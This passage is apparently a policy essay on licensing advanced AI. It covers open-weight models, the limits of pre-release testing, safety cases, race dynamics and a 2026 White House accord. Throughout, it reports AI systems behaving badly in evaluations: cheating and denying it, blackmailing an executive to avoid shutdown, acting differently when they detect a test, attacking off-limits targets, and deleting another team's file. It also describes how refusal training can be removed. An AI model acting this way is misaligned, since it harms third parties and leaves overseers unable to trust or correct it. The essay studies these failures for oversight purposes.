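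A company may not know exactly when one of its models crosses a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR published this view on November 5, nearly four months later. If rules had required Anthropic to stop at that threshold, it might have continued for months without realising it was breaking them.

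### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and pass it on. A court could order the developer and websites to delete their copies, but it could not find every private copy. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it, so controls on large clusters of chips would not stop people from using the remaining copies.

In May 2026, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that open-weight models were only months behind the most capable closed models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI predicted that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, would soon have capabilities comparable to those of the models involved. If the gap were six months, a model that one company closely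 guarded in January would have a freely available equivalent by July. Restricting only the leading companies would therefore delay the spread of its capabilities by just six months.

A regulator could test an open-weight model before approving it for publication, but the test would examine the model together with its settings and the software around it, and people who download the model can change all three. The hundredfold difference that OpenAI measured came entirely from protections in the surrounding instructions and software, which someone running a private copy can leave out.

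Anyone who has a model's weights can also change the model itself. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples, and someone with the weights can undo this by training it on examples of the opposite. This takes much less computing than the original training, because the model already has the knowledge and only the refusals have to be removed. Further training can add skills too, so a model that failed a dangerous task in the regulator's tests might later succeed.

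What an agent can do also depends on how much computing and time it is given. The agents behind most of the Hugging Face attack had used an exceptionally large amount of computing to reason about their tasks. A regulator that tested each agent for an hour would learn little about what it might do in a week. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit how long agents run and repeat the tests when circumstances change. Approval of an open-weight model has to remain valid however people later modify it and however much computing and time they give it, even if they use methods that nobody has invented yet.

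### Whether prevention is the right aim

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capable models to remain widely available, so they instead want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part and resilience is central. They consider resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, the most neglected defence today.

Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the argument in more detail. After the first computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their software and repaired it faster, but governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years and are now used mainly for defence. A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so screening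 orders for synthetic DNA would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object to how much prevention would require. Nuclear non-proliferation took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps paid access to closed ones, and a breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these restrictions. They accept that testing before deployment can be worthwhile because it gives defenders time to prepare.

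Advanced chips are more of a bottleneck than this comparison allows, since so few factories can make them. Restricting them helps control who trains the largest models, but it does little about models that are already public. The objection is right that once the weights are out, most of what can still be done is to protect potential targets.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports the case for resilience too. OpenAI's precautions failed, and Hugging Face's defences ended the intrusion six days before OpenAI's alarm. People could then replace the stolen credentials and repair the flaws. No one had to predict that the attacker would be a group of AI agents.

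The reply is that some failures leave nobody able to repair them. Computer security improved over decades because people were still there after each attack to study it and prepare for the next. That method works badly if one failure can kill a large part of the population, or if an AI system copies itself beyond anyone's reach and resists attempts to stop it. It also works badly if failures come faster than institutions can respond, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has been slow to invest in resilience. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the attack's investigators, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

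The two sides disagree partly about how likely such failures are. Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control can be sufficient without alignment. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will have time to learn from most mistakes and regulators can concentrate on public release, but they will have to act much earlier if the critics are right.

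Resilience is a good answer to harms that people can survive and repair, and governments should not neglect it while they negotiate a treaty. It cannot replace a guarantee of control over systems that might do irreversible damage, because that control has to be secured before the first irreversible step. In July 2026 the agents remained on machines that people could switch off. If a more capable model copied its own weights to the outside world during a test, the irreversible step would come before the regulator had seen the results.

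## What tests before release can establish

Suppose a regulator can examine a system before it can do irreversible damage. A useful certificate would apply to one version of the system, in one setup and for a stated use, because instructions, tools and safeguards all change how a model behaves. It would state an upper limit on the chance that people lose the ability to direct, correct or stop the system. Nobody can prove such a limit mathematically for a frontier model, so the regulator has to infer it from evidence. Evaluators can gather that evidence by testing what the system can do, observing how it tends to behave, and inspecting the model's internal workings.

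### Abilities, behaviour and internal workings

Evaluators test for dangerous abilities by asking a model to do something harmful in a safe setting and seeing how far it gets. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses models in five areas: attacking computer systems, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. If a model cannot do something dangerous even when skilled people try hard to make it succeed, it matters much less whether it would try. But a failed attempt does not prove that the model lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better instructions, more software tools or more computing time.

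A model's success on a test can also mislead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability by hiding strings of text in simulated computer systems and having models exploit security flaws to find them. In one study, all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes took shortcuts or did things the rules prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's ability tests and warns that a model may appear to have a skill when it has only exploited the test.

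Evaluators can discard the runs in which a model cheated if they notice the cheating. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported from past tests, but acknowledges that it may have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks so that software can reliably detect when a model uses one. This makes the count of cheating more trustworthy, but only for the planted loopholes.

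In behavioural tests, evaluators watch what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it hacking tests in a fully simulated environment to see whether it would attack targets that were off limits. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the tests measured what the model attempts rather than what it could do with its safeguards on. In other simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues saw frontier models covertly change code, help users commit fraud, mislabel transcripts to influence later outcomes, and coach whistleblowers.

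Inspecting a model's internal workings could in principle reveal a harmful goal that no test had triggered. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept such as deception, then strengthen or suppress them to see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can interpret only part of what happens inside a frontier model, so finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model has no harmful goal. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide for policymakers from a Washington think tank, says that researchers who find misaligned behaviour in stress tests cannot fully explain or confidently prevent it.

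### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose evaluators run 10,000 tests and the system passes every one. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 in 10,000.

If a system passes every test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests. If the true rate were higher than that, the same number of tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

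A failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000 means up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number could also be zero, and the regulator cannot tell from the tests which is closer. To lower that limit to one in a million, evaluators would need about three million tests without a failure. They could run that many with short questions that a computer can mark, but could hardly do so with agents that work for days on tasks that an expert then has to check.

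Even this bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 scenarios run 100 times each, and the system always behaves the same way in a given scenario. Then the evaluators have learned about only 100 cases, and the bound rises to about 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses. If 1% of real use is unlike anything in the tests, the tests place no limit on failures there, which could add another 10 million. In a study of AI systems that do alignment research, Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure.

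People who want a system to fail also choose how they use it deliberately. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a contest in which participants tried to get past the safeguards of 24 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. At 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

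Agents also influence one another, so tests of single agents may be a poor guide to how a group will behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and did so 94% of the time when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

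After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A company that tested its agents one at a time and then ran them in teams could badly underestimate how often they would cheat.

### Whether models behave differently when tested

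The sample is harder to correct if the model can tell a test from real use. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both people and models were better at spotting tests when the transcripts showed agents at work.

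A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic also asked it to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that recognising a test changes the model's behaviour but doesn't prove it, because whatever made a run seem real might also have made blackmail more likely.

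*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives stronger evidence that a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert actions across 26 kinds of test fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied that awareness, the model misbehaved less if it thought it was being tested and more if it did not. They could not rule out that the training had worked partly by making the model better at noticing tests.

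By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which could cause tests before release to miss dangerous abilities. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

Models do not always behave better when they know they are being tested. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were doing an evaluation, and they attacked another company to get information about it. AISI told GPT-6 Astra that it was doing a hacking evaluation, and the model still went beyond its permitted targets. A model that thinks nothing in a test is real may take risks that it would avoid elsewhere. Tests can therefore overstate a model's danger as well as understate it, but understating it is the more serious error for a regulator issuing licences.

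Suppose a system recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Only about 1,000 of the 10,000 clean tests are then evidence of how it behaves in real use. The bound on its failure rate rises to 3 in 1,000, or up to three million failures in a billion uses. If the system recognises every test, a clean record gives no bound. Evaluators do not know what percentage a system recognises, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

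More realistic tests should help, and evaluators can base them on records of real work. Evaluators can also examine the model's internal workings for signs that it has recognised a test. But tests will have to become more realistic as models improve, because a more capable model will notice smaller discrepancies. Evaluators also cannot safely make a test of a catastrophic act entirely real.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

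A safety case is an argument that a system is safe for a stated use. It breaks that broad claim into narrower ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. Engineers already write safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. The format lets a regulator see which claim would have to be wrong for the whole argument to fail.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, produced something close to a safety case for an AI model. They concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe was very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic's August 2026 report raised the company's rating for misalignment risk to "low", and organised the argument around eight claims:

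1. The models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.
2. The misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is unlikely to do much harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the context-dependent kind.
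6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from general misalignment that Anthropic has missed.
7. Anthropic has considered the relevant threats adequately.
8. The risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment is low.

Anthropic supports its claim about missed general misalignment with experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they support "very unlikely". The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four would fail for different reasons. If each had, for illustration, a 30% chance of missing a serious fault, and their failures were independent, the chance that all four missed it would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If they always failed together, for example because a model hid its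 goals well, the chance would still be 30%.

In October, METR published an outside assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, since a model that lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe is unlikely to cause one, whatever its goals, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

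They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A regulator could therefore accept the rating for the models of July 2026, but could not assume that the same methods would detect danger in a later model.

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. With more access, they might have found better evidence for the safeguards or further weaknesses. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises in 2026 that tested safeguards directly, one on some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and the other on OpenAI's. Both exposed new vulnerabilities.

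The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous also becomes less persuasive as models improve, and a regulator could seldom make it about advanced AI. The safety case would then have to rely on alignment and safeguards, where the reviewers found the evidence least convincing.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR, argues that even checking companies' safety claims is premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Many of the companies' claims are also too vague to confirm or refute.

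Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the conclusions. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and everyone could see which evaluators were too lenient. An authority would need something like this before it could write a standard, since it cannot certify that a system meets a requirement nobody knows how to measure.

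### The case for testing anyway

Tests can still separate bad systems from better ones. Gray Swan measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaging the results over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The company keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Cheating included tampering with the scoring program and crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

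| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, a difference far too large to be due to chance. This gives a regulator good reason to refuse to approve some models for unsupervised work, and shows that developers can do much better than the worst results. The three Google models also differ greatly from one another, so each new model needs its own test even if the developer's earlier model did well.

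Even the best score is far from a guarantee, because an agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8% would cheat about 8,000 times in a million similar tasks. A low score could also partly reflect a model's skill at recognising tests, and evaluators cannot tell how much from the score alone. Running each scenario a few times would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million runs.

Imperfect tests are still useful because they can find faults that a regulator would let through if it waited for perfect tests. AISI found GPT-6 Astra's tendency to attack forbidden targets before release, in a simulation where the model could do no damage. A developer that knows about such a fault can add safeguards, and a customer can keep the model away from sensitive systems. The methods are also improving, since planting loopholes makes it easier to count cheating, and experiments such as Vaid's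 have shown that evaluators need to test models in groups as well as individually.

### How aircraft and medicines get approval

Regulators in other industries license dangerous products without being certain they are safe. American and European regulators expect any given kind of catastrophic failure in a large passenger aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this through test flights alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead test the parts, calculate how likely they are to fail together, and add backups. The resulting argument that the aircraft is safe enough is much like a safety case.

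Safety approval before release can still miss a dangerous fault. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after regulators had approved a flight-control system that could act on data from one faulty sensor. Regulators grounded the fleet, investigators identified the fault, and Boeing changed the design before the aircraft returned to service.

Drug trials have the same statistical limits as AI tests. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect up to about 1 patient in 1,000. Regulators approve the drug for a stated use when the benefits seem to outweigh the risks, then collect reports from doctors and patients. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed that long-term use increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

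An AI regulator could copy much of this by licensing particular uses, requiring an argument as well as test results, and continuing to collect evidence after approval.

Aviation engineers can multiply the failure rates of parts to estimate the risk that a whole system fails, because they understand how the parts work and what makes them fail together. Nobody can yet divide a frontier model into parts with known failure rates. Drug regulators also lack a complete theory of the human body, but they can randomly assign patients to treatment. A pill also has the same chemical composition inside and outside the trial, whereas an AI system may change after approval. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that agents that keep learning in use could change so much that the original tests no longer apply.

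Products in these industries rarely behave differently under test, but it has happened elsewhere. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions in ordinary driving. People had written the deception into the software, and investigators could eventually find it there. An AI model might learn similar behaviour without any engineer intending it, and its weights contain no readable instruction for an inspector to find.

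The Volkswagen case suggests a way to license AI systems in stages. A regulator could first allow a system to do a small amount of closely monitored work, with limited access to other systems, and expand the licence as its track record grew. Real use would supply the representative sample that tests before release cannot. But this would work only for failures that people can reverse, and a system that understood the licensing process might behave well only until it gained broader access.

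## Whether AI companies can regulate themselves

Most of the evidence a regulator would need to license a model comes from the company that built it, and the company can act on that evidence within hours. Governments are much slower, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares them with Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but it did not come into force until August 2024. ChatGPT was released between those dates, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that had barely considered them.

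Knowledge and speed help only if companies want to use them for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can motivate them through a "race to the top" that works largely through hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

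The spread of safety frameworks, in which companies set out the dangers they will test for and how they will respond, fits this account. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were asking for such documents in the same months, so competition for recruits may have had little influence. The mechanism also favours practices that outsiders can see. Someone choosing between two job offers can read a published policy, but can't tell whether the company rushed the tests behind it. Amodei acknowledges that a company has the most influence on its rivals when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

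### How a race erodes caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the opposite pressure in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, and the other teams' safety levels don't affect that probability.

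A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for hostility. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is its lead over the second team. The probability of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e.

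If two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and a hostility of 0.5, the leader divides its lead of 0.2 by the hostility and chooses a safety level of 0.4, which makes the probability of disaster 60%. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to cut its safety. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.4. It would then race, because winning would be worth more than the 0.3 it would get from losing. The leader therefore goes no higher than 0.4, even though both teams would prefer a safer race.

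At a hostility of 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2 and the risk would rise to 80%. With a lead of 0.5 and the original hostility, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

The average risk depends on what the teams know. The table gives the model's results when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
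|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility both increase the risk in every column, although at very low hostility an extra team can reduce it slightly, because the winner is then likely to be more capable. Information also increases the risk. Teams that know nothing about anyone's position all choose the same moderate caution, whereas a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger rises as teams know more about themselves and one another. The table supports this only in part, since the risk is no higher when teams also know their rivals' capabilities than when they know only their own, and at lower hostility it is lower. Knowing about rivals does increase the risk when capabilities vary much more widely.

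These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single winner and leaves out lawsuits, customers and inspectors. It also assumes that every precaution slows a company down. Amodei would object that a careful company may end up faster because it attracts better engineers. Each view could be right about some precautions. Publishing a policy takes little effort and impresses recruits, but holding back a finished model for three months puts a company at a serious disadvantage, and outsiders may never learn about any harm the delay prevented.

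### What became of earlier promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on the public evidence that they had kept these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

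A company with a low score may have kept its promise without publicizing it, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But a promise that outsiders cannot check gives rivals no reason to be more careful, so secrecy weakens competition on safety even when the company has kept its promise.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Compliance was uneven. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft in time for the summit but missed its own deadline for the final version. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report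 on the model, and argued that the release was experimental.

A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model has it. The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and can rewrite the framework afterwards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to disclose any relaxation publicly.

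Anthropic originally committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This is a serious argument for a single company, because if it stops alone, less cautious developers will build the same systems slightly later. But the companies' most demanding promises are the ones that bind them when rivals are close behind, and both OpenAI and Anthropic loosened theirs for that situation.

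### The White House accord

The present American arrangement dates from September 29, 2026, when President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not among them. The accord has four steps for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

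1. They monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

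The first step covers training as well as deployment, so in principle the accord would have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Several signatories needed such a rule. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models, running in test environments, entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

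The accord carries no penalties. Scribner, Mills and Curi report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026) that House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a set of voluntary commitments. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police one another because their businesses were at stake. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. They also quote the computer scientist Robin Jia, who doubts that self-policing deserves so much faith as models become more powerful.

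On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord's board committee is a sensible response to companies failing to act on what they know, because it gives the people who find a fault a route around the executives. However, its members still owe their duties to the company, and the accord does not require them to tell anyone outside the company what they learn.

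Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it was to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). One of its leaders is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

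The task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on December 3, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

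The standards are due only four months after the signing, which is faster than any legislature would have managed. But each company will write its own minimum standards and choose its own auditor, and its board will judge whether it has complied. A company could therefore meet every deadline without delaying any of its models.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Two weeks before the accord, Amodei, the head of one of its signatories, had asked for much more. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

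Amodei saw little sense in calls for a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying their alignment would have taught researchers little about dangerous systems. Current models do show such faults, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. Under the plan, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

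The proposal has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, every frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries agree, with help from their governments, on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI responded favourably to the proposal.

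In the November follow-up, Amodei outlined a law built on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could take over AI research, so that the research never became fully automatic, and slow frontier progress as a whole. Anthropic has taken what Amodei calls first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this belief corresponds to a high value of e, which leads even a worried leader to keep racing.

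### How embedded evaluators work

Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October. They have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Amodei describes their job as checking that the company follows its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess both its finished models and how it trains them. An evaluator inside the company can read the training records and question the people who wrote them, whereas one who sees only a finished model has to infer from its behaviour what went wrong in training.

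Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators therefore examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in testing frontier models and hold no equity in the company. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

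Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can remove confidential details. METR may then disclose the removals and say whether the missing material matters to its findings. In its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see that they were taking a good deal on trust.

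The race model offers some support for these redactions. Detailed evidence about a company's abilities could show rivals how close they are and how to catch up. Evidence about its precautions should slow the race, because a company that can see its rivals being careful has less reason to cut corners. Evaluators could best support a slowdown by publishing evidence about precautions and withholding evidence about abilities, but the two often overlap, as in measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

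The communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's whole plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would drop any part that got in its way. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replies that banks admit them only because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, while evaluators on equal pay would depend on funders with a stake in it. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron until the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

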